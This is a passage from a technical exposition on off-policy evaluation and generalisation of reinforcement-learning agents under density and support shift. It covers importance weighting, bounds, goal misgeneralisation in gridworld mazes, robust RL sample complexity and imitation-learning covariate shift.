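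Reweighting trajectories sometimes works better than reweighting levels. In the test with a failure rate of 0.2, reweighting levels cannot help because the level is new. The trajectory weights for the first two moves, however, lie between 0.8 and 1.07, so a short episode is easy to reweight.

### Weighting visits to states

Trajectory weights can also be far larger than the problem requires. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions, in which the data come from an agent that chooses at random. Evaluating an agent that always takes the first action requires only the average reward for that action, which can be estimated from a modest log. Trajectory weighting, however, uses only episodes in which the random agent took the first action every time. With 20 steps, that is about one episode in a million.

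The alternative is to weight each visit to a state and action by how much more often it occurs under the target conditions. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time spent on a state and action, with later steps counting less because of a discount factor $\gamma$. The expected return is then

$$J=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\!\left[\frac{d_{\text{target}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)}\;r(s,a)\right]$$

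Researchers often call these *stationary ratios*. They require the data to cover the relevant states and actions, but not the particular sequences in which they occur.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulated home-visiting programme that illustrates the difference between trajectory weights and state–action ratios. Each family is in one of five states and moves by at most one state at a time. The evaluator uses data from one policy to estimate the result of another, which concentrates visits on the families in greatest need. Calculated from the probabilities in the example, the second moment of the trajectory weights is several billion after 64 steps. The second moment of the long-run state–action ratios is about 1.5, however long the programme lasts.

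This advantage depends on recording everything that affects what happens next. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that when states aren't fully observed, the variance of general-purpose methods usually still grows exponentially with the horizon. If an agent sees only a camera image, weighting images as though they were states can give a wrong answer. Stationary ratios also predict averages, so they don't directly give the chance of a crash within the first 100 steps. They remain undefined for any state the data cannot contain.

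In *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023) used stationary ratios to predict how policies trained in simulation would perform elsewhere, combining simulated visits with a limited log from the target environment. For a real robot arm, the mean squared error was about 2.6 times smaller than when they assumed the simulator was right. Three standard ratio methods that used the log without the simulator did worse than the simulator alone on this task. In tests between pairs of simulators, predictions got worse as the environments diverged, and significantly worse once the difference passed 60%. The method also needs a log that covers the relevant states and actions well.

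### What capping the weights can and cannot fix

A common response to very large weights is to cap them. This *truncation* reduces variance but introduces bias, and the trade-off depends on how weak the overlap is. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) gives the example of a queue in which the state is the number of people waiting. The new policy makes people arrive faster. Any queue length is possible under both policies, but the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one grows without limit as the queue lengthens.

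In the standard model of a queue with one server, suppose the server is busy half the time in the data. The second moment of the ratio is only 1.14 if the new policy makes the server busy 60% of the time, but it is infinite if the policy makes it busy 80% of the time.

Mehrabi and Wager cap the ratios inside a *doubly robust* estimator, which uses a model to predict returns and weighted data to correct the model's errors. When the second moment is finite, a suitable cap doesn't reduce accuracy in the long run, and the error shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the amount of data. When it is infinite, the estimate still converges to the true value, but more slowly. No method can guarantee a faster rate for the broad class of problems they study.

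These results concern large samples, and a cap can do serious harm in a small one. If the Bridge is closed in one training level in ten thousand, capping the weight of 9,000 at 100 and self-normalising gives an expected return of about 0.77. The training average is 0.80 and the true test average is 0.53, so the prediction misses most of the drop. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes a similar problem in checks of whether weighting has made two groups comparable. When the weights vary greatly, both capping and self-normalising push the result towards perfect balance.

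Truncation cannot help with the Annex, because there is no weight to cap. A doubly robust estimator still produces a number, but the log contains no data from the Annex to correct the model, so that part of the prediction is extrapolation.

### Reporting a range

Where the support is missing, an evaluator can report bounds. Suppose rewards are scaled so that every return lies between 0 and 1, 10% of the test lies outside the training support, and the weighted data give an average of 0.7 for the supported cases. The unsupported cases could all score 0 or all score 1, so the true average lies between

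$$0.9\times0.7=0.63\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times0.7+0.1=0.73$$

The range holds only if outcomes in the supported cases are unchanged, and it has to be wider if the 0.7 is uncertain. More training data can make the 0.7 more precise, but it won't reduce the 0.1 gap between the bounds.

Bounds also help when an evaluator cannot tell an impossible state from a very rare one. Treating a rare state as unsupported makes the range wider than necessary but still correct, while treating an impossible state as supported can make the range wrong. It is therefore safer to treat doubtful states as unsupported.

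Long episodes make the bounds much less informative. With the 1% chance of a new transition per step and an average of 0.7 in supported episodes, the range is 0.26 to 0.89 for 100 steps and practically 0 to 1 for 500. The evaluator can narrow the range if rewards accumulate evenly during the episode, because everything before the first new transition is still supported. On average, 63% of the steps in a 100-step episode come before that point, so the gap between the bounds falls from 0.63 to 0.37.

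*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) narrows the range by assuming that average outcomes change smoothly, so that two cases a distance $d$ apart differ in average outcome by at most $L\times d$, for some chosen $L$. Suppose training covers friction values up to 0.8, the agent scores 0.7 at that value, and the unsupported 10% of the test has a friction of 0.9. With $L=1$, the agent must score between 0.6 and 0.8 on that 10%, and the overall range shrinks from 0.63–0.73 to 0.69–0.71.

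This precision depends entirely on $L$. Khan and colleagues tested several values on a yeast dataset, and the supported data eventually contradicted the values 1 and 2. Data can therefore show that $L$ is too small, but not that it is large enough outside the support. For example, a robot may grip well up to a friction of 0.85 and then jam. The theory also covers only single decisions, and Chen and colleagues list equally tight bounds for whole trajectories as an open problem.

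Another option is to collect the missing data. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, add a limited number of trial episodes, called probes, to an existing log. They choose the policy for these episodes to minimise the second moment of the stationary ratios:

$$\Psi=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_{\text{target}}(s,a)^2}{d_{\text{combined}}(s,a)}$$

Here $d_{\text{combined}}$ describes the log and the probes together. A state–action pair that matters for the target policy but is almost absent from the data makes $\Psi$ very large, so the method sends probes towards it. In a gridworld, LunarLander and a driving study based on real traffic logs, the method predicted performance more accurately than using the log alone or choosing probes in other ways.

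Probes start where the logged episodes start and follow the same dynamics. If the log came from an agent that always took the Tunnel, a few probes could cross the Bridge and supply the missing data. No probe could reach the Annex, so the evaluator would have to place the agent there and run it.

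## When agents fail under density shift

An agent's return can fall after a density shift because a familiar situation has become more common. Usually the agent was never good at that situation, but its training score stayed high because the situation was rare. Reweighting can predict how far the return will fall, but it doesn't explain why.

### Which changes of frequency are harmless

Some density shifts do no harm. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if an agent can tell which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in every level, because what the agent does in one level doesn't restrict what it can do in another. That policy is still optimal when some levels become more common and others rarer. It is also still optimal when the frequencies of starting positions change, if it acts optimally in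 every reachable state.

An optimal agent's average return can still fall, because hard levels may have become more common. *Regret* separates this from failure. It is the best possible return in a level $\theta$ minus the agent's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level. A policy with zero regret in every level has zero regret in any mixture of them. The agent that wastes three moves in the Tunnel has regret 0 when the Bridge is open and 0.3 when it is closed. Its average regret rises from 0.03 in training to 0.27 in the closed-bridge test, although its behaviour in each level does not change.

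The argument doesn't cover every change of frequency. Suppose the Tunnel takes one extra move to cross, so that the route through it returns 0.7, and fog hides the Bridge until the agent tries to step onto it. Trying the Bridge first returns 0.8 if it is open and 0.6 if it is closed. That averages 0.78 in training, which is better than the Tunnel's 0.7, but only 0.62 in the closed-bridge test. The best policy in training is no longer the best in the test because the agent can't see which level it is in and has to choose based on how often the Bridge was open in training.

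A change in the dynamics can have the same effect in clear weather. Suppose ice on the Bridge makes each attempt to leave it fail 10% of the time in training and 90% of the time in the test. The Bridge route then returns 0.79 in training and −0.1 in the test. Every transition in the test was possible in training, but the agent should take the Tunnel in the test.

In practice, few trained agents are optimal in every reachable state. The network may be too small to represent the best policy, or training may stop before finding it. The agent may also have visited some states too rarely to learn what to do there. Rare states have little weight in the training average, so errors there tend to remain.

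### A proxy goal that costs almost nothing in training

In one of the environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner will do almost as well as one that looks for the cheese, so running to the corner is a *proxy goal*. If the cheese later turns up elsewhere and the mouse still runs skilfully to the corner, researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent remains competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

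Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort levels by whether they can expose the proxy:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is *distinguishing*, by a margin $C$, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a regret above $C$ under the intended goal.

Let distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of the test, with all other levels non-distinguishing and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so assume only that it finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The theorem is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal throughout the test and has test regret above $\beta C$.

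The proof builds such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal everywhere, which costs nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level:

$$\text{training regret}\;\le\;(1-\alpha)\times0+\alpha\times1\;=\;\alpha\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

Suppose the share and the tolerance are both 1%, 90% of test levels are distinguishing, and the margin is 0.8. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in the test. This can happen even when the agent sees exactly which level it is in, so the failure does not depend on missing information.

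The theorem proves that such a policy exists and would pass, but not that training will find it. A share of distinguishing levels above the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is not necessarily safe. If a policy that pursues the proxy loses only 0.2 in each distinguishing level, it stays within tolerance until the share exceeds $5\varepsilon$.

The theorem's result does not change abruptly when $\alpha$ reaches zero and the density shift becomes a support shift. For a developer with a tolerance of 1%, a share of one in a million permits the proxy just as a share of zero does. However, the difference can matter a great deal to an evaluator who has a log of training episodes. At a share of 1%, a log of 10,000 episodes contains about 100 from distinguishing levels, and reweighting these would reveal the low test return in advance, with an effective sample size of about 100. At a share of zero, the log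 contains no such episodes to reweight.

### How common the distinguishing levels had to be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three gridworld mazes, each 13 by 13 cells. In Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest and only chests earn reward, so an agent in a test maze with ten keys and three chests can use only three of the keys. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training began to work.

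| Gridworld | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Test level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys too | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

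"Ordinary training" here means *domain randomisation*, which draws every training level from one fixed distribution. The researchers varied the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1 and added runs with shares of 0 and 1 for comparison. At any positive share, the test is a density shift, and the density ratio of a distinguishing level is $1/\alpha$. This ratio is 10 at a share of 0.1 and 100,000 at a share of 0.00001.

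Below the threshold, the agents still did well in the usual training levels. In the test levels they scored well on the proxy goal, reaching the corner or the dish, and in Keys and Chests they carried more keys than they could use. This is good evidence that they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal.

The agents failed despite having many examples to learn from. In Cheese in the Corner, training ran for 200 million steps at 128 steps per maze, which is about 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of these mazes, about 16,000, had the cheese placed at random, ordinary training still produced a mouse that ran to the corner. Much longer training helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish, the only gridworld with reported results for it.

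Earlier work had suggested a lower threshold. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues found that a share of 2% prevented the failure in a modified version of the video game CoinRun, where the agent should collect a coin. They did not try smaller shares. Because thresholds differ this much between environments, an evaluator can't assume that 2%, or any other figure, will be enough in a new environment.

### Choosing levels by regret

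The developers can instead train on the levels where the agent has the most to gain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse the *minimax regret* objective, which selects the policy whose regret is smallest in the mixture of levels where that policy does worst. If the agent can see the level, some policy has zero regret in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any test drawn from the same set of possible levels, whatever the share of distinguishing levels in training. The guarantee assumes an exact search for the worst mixture, but it weakens only in proportion to the error in a nearly exact search. It also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels.

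Choosing levels with the lowest *return* would not work, because the search would settle on mazes where the cheese is walled off. Every policy gets zero return in those mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. When the researchers tried this, the agents failed even in the usual training levels.

The simpler of two practical methods, robust prioritised level replay, works as follows:

1. Draw new levels from the ordinary training distribution.
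2. Run the agent in each and estimate its regret.
3. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096.
4. Train the agent only on levels from the store, updating the estimates as it improves.

A mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so a distinguishing level tends to stay in the store once it enters, and the agent trains on it repeatedly. The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels by adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting position, so one distinguishing level can produce many similar levels. Both methods usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above $\alpha$, so mistakes on these levels substantially reduced the average reward in training too.

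In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked at a share of 1%, where ordinary training had failed. ACCEL did best when a graph algorithm supplied the highest possible return in each maze, which made its regret estimates more accurate. With those estimates, it worked in all three gridworlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Developers seldom know the highest possible return, so the researchers also tried an estimate based on the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so an agent rarely happened to get a high return there, and its regret looked smaller than it was.

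Regret-based training also took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because the agent has to play the levels under consideration as well. When the researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze, some of the trained agents still failed at certain positions. An average over random test levels could hide these failures.

The standard version of ACCEL did not help at a share of exactly zero. Its edits never changed whether the cheese was in the corner, so no distinguishing level could enter the store. Another version, whose last edit moved the cheese to a random place, filled the store with distinguishing levels even at a share of zero and could prevent the failure. Its edits widened the training support, so the test was only a density shift relative to the levels on which the agent now trained, although it was still a support shift relative to the original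 level generator.

### How rarity slows learning

Developers can select a level directly, but an agent often has to reach a rare state by acting, and it may have little influence over how often it gets there. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, study this problem. Their agent practises in one environment, but its policy must perform well under the worst transition probabilities within a set distance of the training ones. They measure the difficulty by the *supremal visitation ratio*:

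$$C_{vr}=\sup_{\pi,\,s,\,h}\;\frac{P_{\text{worst}}(s_h=s\mid\pi)}{P_{\text{train}}(s_h=s\mid\pi)}$$

The denominator is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ in training, and the numerator is the same probability under the worst transitions for that policy. The ratio is the largest density ratio that any policy could produce in any state at any step. It equals 1 if nothing changes, and it is infinite if the worst transitions can take a policy to a state it could not reach in training.

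He and colleagues prove bounds on the cumulative regret, which is the total shortfall in worst-case return over $K$ training episodes. Their algorithm's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$, ignoring logarithms and factors for the numbers of states, actions and steps. They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least this order in some environment. The average shortfall per episode thus shrinks like $\sqrt{C_{vr}/K}$. In the hardest environments, the number of episodes a learner needs to reach a given accuracy is proportional to $C_{vr}$, so it needs a hundred times as many episodes when the ratio is a hundred times larger.

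A toy environment from the same paper makes the ratio concrete. In training, chance takes the agent to a fork with probability $\beta$, and otherwise to a safe reward of ½. At the fork, one of ten actions earns a reward of 1 with probability 5/6, while the other nine earn it with probability ½. The worst case moves one third of the probability towards the worse outcome at both stages. The agent then reaches the fork with probability $\beta+\tfrac13$, and even the best action fails half the time. The density ratio is largest for the state of having chosen the best action and received nothing:

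$$C_{vr}=\frac{\tfrac12\left(\beta+\tfrac13\right)}{\tfrac16\,\beta}=3+\frac1\beta$$

With $\beta$ at 1%, the ratio is 103. In 1,000 training episodes, the agent reaches the fork about ten times, where it has ten actions to try. A wrong choice lowers the average return by 0.003 in training but by 0.11 in the worst case. When He and colleagues trained agents for 1,000 episodes with progressively smaller values of $\beta$, the learned policies fell further short of the best worst-case return.

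They also construct an environment in which the ratio is $2^{2A}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. The agent must learn which action is best in a single state that is rare in training but common in the worst case. The cumulative regret of any algorithm can be on the order of $2^A\sqrt K$. With ten actions, the agent visits the state about once in 2.1 million training episodes, but in half of all episodes in the worst case. Trying each action there once would take about 21 million training episodes on average.

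Every state in this test was possible in training, so this is a density shift. Yet after a million training episodes, there is a 62% chance that the agent has never visited the state that decides half of its test episodes. More training would eventually help, unlike in Lu and colleagues' two-state example, where the agent can never leave the good state during training. But for a developer who can run only a million episodes, an extreme density shift can be as hard to train for as a support shift.

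### Limits on the size of the shift

Whether such a shift counts as large depends on the measure of distance. He and colleagues' example uses total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Even a distance of ½ allows half of all probability to move onto a state that almost never occurred in training.

The chi-squared divergence penalises high density ratios much more heavily. If $w$ is the density ratio, then

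$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]-1$$

If the limit on this divergence is 1, the probability of a state can rise from one in 2.1 million in training to only about 0.07%, so mistakes there still have little effect. He and colleagues have to raise the limit to about 524,000 to make the state as common as it is in the hard example.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, use this property to remove the condition on the supremal visitation ratio. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and a chi-squared limit of $\sigma$, their algorithm has a cumulative regret of order

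$$\sqrt{H^4(1+\sigma)SAK}$$

apart from logarithms. The factor $1+\sigma$ is the largest second moment that the one-step density ratio can have, the same quantity that limits the effective sample size in importance weighting. The result does not make He and colleagues' hard example easy, because $\sigma$ is enormous there.

Ghosh and colleagues overstate the case when they also write that rarely visited states cause no such problem under the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A divergence of only 6.6 nats is enough to raise a probability from one in 2.1 million to one half. Their bound for this case grows as the smallest positive transition probability shrinks. The number of episodes it implies also includes a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, which is about 66 million for episodes of three steps. Their corresponding lower bound lacks that factor, so the number actually needed may be far smaller.

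### Errors that lead to rare states

An agent's own mistakes can also cause a density shift. This is a long-standing problem in imitation learning, where the agent copies an expert's actions instead of learning from reward. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns from a human driver. Whether the driver was braking a moment ago almost perfectly predicts whether they are braking now, so the car learns to repeat its last action. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking and ends up in situations the driver rarely or never demonstrated.

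Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes of this *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of inputs. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in states the expert visits. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Let $C$ be the largest density ratio (the learner's visits to a state divided by the expert's). *Behavioural cloning* trains the learner only to predict the expert's recorded actions.

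| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Density ratio | Extra cost of cloning, at most | Extra cost with more help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | No lasting shift | 0, with unlimited data | No help needed |
| Goldilocks | No | At most $C$ | $\min(TCu\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon)$ | Order of $T\varepsilon$, with a simulator |
| Hard | No | Infinite | $T^2\varepsilon$ | At most $uT\varepsilon$, with an expert on call |

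The easy regime is the benign case. The policy class includes the expert's policy, so with enough data the learner makes no errors and stays in the states the expert visits. In the other regimes some error is unavoidable, and how much it hurts performance depends on which states it leads to. In the hard regime, the $T^2$ arises because a mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and may take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it can keep making mistakes for the rest of the episode.

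With an episode of 100 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and $u=1$, cloning can add a cost of up to 10 in the hard regime. If the density ratio is at most 9, as in the closed-bridge test, the limit is 0.9. The limit rises with $C$ until the ratio reaches 100, then stays at 10, so a finite ratio of 9,000 gives no better guarantee than an infinite one. A learner may do much better than these upper limits.

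In the hard regime, the learner has to ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, because the recorded demonstrations don't cover them. In the Goldilocks regime, the demonstrations do cover those states, though perhaps rarely. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, runs the learner in a simulator to find out which states it visits, then corrects the training for the difference between those visits and the expert's. Each correction changes the policy and therefore the states it visits, so ALICE has to train a separate policy for each time step or repeat the process until the policy converges.

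Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems fall in the Goldilocks regime. But they found that the usual imitation-learning benchmarks fall in the easy regime, where plain cloning gave excellent results. High scores on those benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that a learner would recover from its own mistakes.

### When training without noise works better

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that training in the test conditions, the obvious remedy when rarity in training causes failure, is not always the best use of a limited training budget. They rebuilt Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout as small gridworlds and made 60 variants. In the main comparison, one group of agents trained in a noisy version of a game and another trained without noise, and both were tested in the noisy version. In several variants, the agents trained without noise scored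 higher. The title compares this to practising tennis indoors before a match in the wind.

To create the noise, Bono and colleagues listed the game's states, added a random number to the probability of moving between each pair, and rescaled the results. Some jumps that had been impossible became possible, so the test was a support shift in the transitions. The listed states were all reachable in the original game, so for agents that choose actions from the current state alone, the inputs may have shifted only in density.

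Another experiment used ghosts that could teleport in Pac-Man, which also adds new transitions. The Pong variants are closer to a pure density shift, because the computer's paddle either moved at random or tended to follow the ball. Agents trained against one paddle and tested against the other still did better, but by a smaller margin. According to the paper's text, these agents trained against the random paddle and were tested against the one that followed the ball, but the figure captions give the reverse.

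To look for an explanation, Bono and colleagues measured the share of state-action combinations that only one agent in each pair had tried. This share was higher on average in the games where noise-free training did worse, which fits the idea that agents fail when training leaves out experience they need in the test. They also report positive correlations between this share and the reward gap, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. But they define the gap as the noise-free agents' reward minus the other agents' reward, so a positive correlation would mean that noise-free training did relatively better when the share was higher, which contradicts that idea.

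The effect is consistent with the theory. In the noisy game, no policy can beat the optimal one, but the agents that trained with noise had not found it after 1,000 episodes, even though their scores had levelled off. The shift also hurt both groups, which scored lower when the test was noisier. The comparison between them does not measure how much either lost.

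## When agents fail under support shift

After a support shift, an agent's behaviour in the new states depends on how its network generalises from the states it was trained on. Sometimes this works well, but in some new states no learner could do better than guess.

### A choice that training cannot inform

Lu and colleagues' environment, in which training never leaves the good state, shows how much this ignorance can hurt performance. An episode has three steps, each earning a reward of 1 in the good state and nothing in the bad state. In the bad state, one of two actions leads out with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$, but the learner doesn't know which is which. For each state and action, the test's transition probabilities can differ from those in training by up to $\rho$ in total variation distance, and the agent is supposed to do well in the worst such test.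 In that test, an agent in the good state moves to the bad state with probability $\rho$ at every step.

Suppose $\rho=0.1$, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$. The agent earns 1 in the first step. With probability 0.9 it is still in the good state at the second step, which is worth 1 immediately and another 0.9 on average in the third. Otherwise it is in the bad state. The better action then gets it back for the third step with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.4, because the worst test also takes 0.1 off each of these chances. The expected returns are

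$$1+0.9\times1.9+0.1\times0.8=2.79\qquad\text{and}\qquad1+0.9\times1.9+0.1\times0.4=2.75$$

Every agent has a return of 3 in training. In the test, an agent that makes the right choice loses 0.21, and one that makes the wrong choice loses 0.25. Of the second agent's loss, 0.21 is therefore unavoidable and 0.04 is regret. This regret equals $\rho(p-q)$, how often the test leads to the new state multiplied by how much the choice there matters.

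Because the two versions of the environment produce identical training data, a learner's chance of picking the worse action in one version and its chance of doing so in the other must add up to 1. In at least one version, it is therefore wrong at least half the time. Lu and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the expected cumulative regret over $K$ training episodes, in whichever version is worse for the learner:

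$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(K)]\;\ge\;\frac{\rho\,(p-q)}{2}\,K$$

With the numbers above, the bound is $0.02K$, or 0.02 per episode however many episodes there are. After a density shift with a finite supremal visitation ratio, the average shortfall per episode can instead shrink towards zero. Lu and colleagues also join $H$ copies of the example end to end, which makes the bound grow in proportion to $\rho HK$. With ten copies, an episode lasts 30 steps and guessing leaves a shortfall of 0.2 per episode.

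### Asking a simulator about the missing state

The problem disappears if the developers have what theorists call a *generative model*, a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a sampled next state. Lu and colleagues distinguish this from the simulators agents usually train in, where an agent can reach a state only by acting.

With a generative model, the developers could try one of the two actions in the bad state 20 times and conclude that it is the better one if it succeeds at least 15 times. This rule would be wrong about 1% of the time if the action is the better one and about 2% if it is the worse one. A stored dataset would work just as well if it contained enough visits to the bad state. Other researchers had already found efficient algorithms for this whole class of problems, but those algorithms relied on either a generative model or such a dataset.

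Querying helps only if the simulator is roughly accurate in the state in question. The theory assumes this by requiring the test transitions to stay within $\rho$ of the simulator's in every state, including those that training never visits. Developers may have had little reason to check a real simulator's accuracy in those unvisited states.

Developers who can't query arbitrary states may still be able to change what happens during training episodes. If they put the agent in the bad state at the second step of 1% of episodes, it would need about 2,000 episodes to try one action there 20 times. The support shift would then become a density shift, and the average training score would hardly change.

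Some published robustness guarantees exclude support shift in ways that are easy to miss. Lu and colleagues point out that earlier papers on total variation defined the distance to allow only test transitions that training could also produce. They prove that the main formula in those papers holds without this restriction, so the earlier results still apply. Other guarantees may not extend so easily, so it is worth checking which test environments their definition of distance allows.

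### When there is nothing to get wrong

The agent's ignorance does no harm if the second factor in the regret formula, $p-q$, is zero. For example, if the bad state has no exit, the worst-case return is $1+0.9+0.81=2.71$ for every agent, and knowing more about the bad state would not raise it. Theorists call such a state a *fail state*. The term also covers a group of states where none earns any reward and the agent can never leave the group.

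Lu and colleagues use a weaker condition, *vanishing minimal value*, which requires that in at least one state, even the best policy has a worst-case return of zero. Every fail state meets this condition. If $\rho$ is 0.1, so does a state that earns nothing but has a 10% chance per step of leading to a reward. The agent can escape from that state in training, but not in the worst-case test environment.

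This condition removes the difficulty because of how the worst test treats each step. It takes a share $\rho$ of the probability away from the best outcomes and sends it to the worst state. If the worst state is worth zero, that share adds nothing to the expected return. The remaining $1-\rho$ falls on outcomes that training could also produce, and after rescaling, none of them is more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times as likely as in training. For a function $V$ whose smallest value is zero, this gives

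$$\min_{\text{distance}\,\le\,\rho}\mathbb{E}[V]\;=\;(1-\rho)\min_{\text{ratio}\,\le\,1/(1-\rho)}\mathbb{E}[V]$$

The left-hand side allows a support shift, while the right-hand side allows only a density shift with bounded ratios and discounts the result. With $\rho=0.1$, the ratio for a single step is at most 1.11. Over 30 steps, these ratios could compound to make a state about 24 times as common, but the discount would also compound, reducing that state's weight to about 1/24.

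Under this condition, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm that trains only by acting in the training environment and whose cumulative regret grows like $\sqrt K$. Ignoring logarithms, the number of episodes it needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return is at most of order

$$\min\{H,\,1/\rho\}\;\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. With 100 steps, the first factor is 100 if $\rho$ is zero and 10 if $\rho$ is 0.1. Preparing for a larger shift takes fewer episodes, because the worst test is then more likely to have ended the useful part of the episode early, and later decisions matter less.

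Some practical problems have a natural fail state. In the inventory example from the same paper, a shop decides how much stock to order, and customer demand may differ from demand in training. If unfilled orders pass a threshold, the shop enters an emergency state it cannot leave. The shop can therefore learn a robust ordering policy from the training environment alone.

The condition is strict. A new state that is bad but escapable doesn't meet it. In the two-state example, the bad state has a worst-case value of 0.8 at the second step. Developers also can't meet the condition by adding an imaginary fail state to their model. Lu and colleagues note that this would change nothing when $\rho$ is zero, but when $\rho$ is positive, the worst test could send the agent to the imaginary state, so the agent would be preparing for a different problem.

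The guarantee also covers only the worst case. In a real test, the trained agent may reach a new state and do nothing useful there, even though a competent agent could recover. Its return would be no lower than the guaranteed value, because that value is calculated as if the new state were worthless, but it could still be well below what was possible.

### Turning an unseen input into an unseen combination

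If the choices in a new state do matter, the agent needs some link between that state and familiar ones. The two-state example has no such link, because nothing about the good state indicates which action works in the bad one. Designers can assume a link, for instance that the same action works best everywhere. But a wrong assumption leads to wrong actions, and data from the old states may not reveal the mistake, as in the example with red and blue squares.

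Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, describe one kind of link precisely. Their method, *bilinear transduction*, predicts the output for a new input by comparing that input with a training example. Suppose a network has to learn a function from training inputs between 20 and 40, and the test input is 45. The method works as follows:

1. During training, it rewrites each input as another training input, called the *anchor*, plus a difference. For example, 38 could be 30 + 8. The network learns to predict the output from the anchor and the difference.
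2. At test time, it looks for anchors whose difference from 45 is one that also occurs between two training inputs. Training differences run from −20 to 20, so any anchor between 25 and 40 will do.
3. It picks one of these, say 30, which gives a difference of 15. The anchor is a training input, and the difference is familiar because it occurs between 20 and 35.
4. It predicts the output from the pair (30, 15).

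Training never contained that pair, because 30 + 15 lies outside the training range. The test is still a support shift, but it now combines familiar parts in a new way.

An arbitrary network could still give any answer for the new pair. Netanyahu and colleagues therefore restrict the prediction to a sum of $p$ products, each with one factor that depends only on the difference $\Delta$ and one that depends only on the anchor $x'$:

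$$h(x)=f_1(\Delta)\,g_1(x')+\dots+f_p(\Delta)\,g_p(x')$$

A small table shows why this helps. Suppose there is only one product, and for a small difference the outputs at two anchors are 2 and 4. For a large difference, the output at the first anchor is 3 and the output at the second is missing. The second anchor doubles the output, so the missing number must be 6. With more products, the network works out missing outputs on the same principle but needs more familiar combinations to do it.

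Many functions have this form. A sine wave needs two products, because $\sin(x'+\Delta)=\sin\Delta\cos x'+\cos\Delta\sin x'$. In simple tests, bilinear transduction extrapolated well on periodic functions, while ordinary networks failed outside the training range. Bilinear transduction did much worse on a polynomial. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute its success on periodic functions to their symmetries, which keep the number of products low. A low number of products can't be the whole explanation, because a polynomial of degree $d$ needs only $d+1$. Perhaps the training data did not determine the polynomial's products accurately enough.

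The method comes with a theorem, which requires three assumptions:

- **Coverage.** If the differences and the anchors are each divided into two groups, there are four kinds of pair. Training must cover three of them, and the test may include the fourth. A number $\kappa$ limits the density ratios involved.
- **Form.** The true function must be exactly a sum of $p$ products for the anchors the method uses.
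- **Variety.** The pairs from the first group of differences and the first group of anchors must vary enough to determine all $p$ products. A number $\sigma^2$ measures how much they vary.

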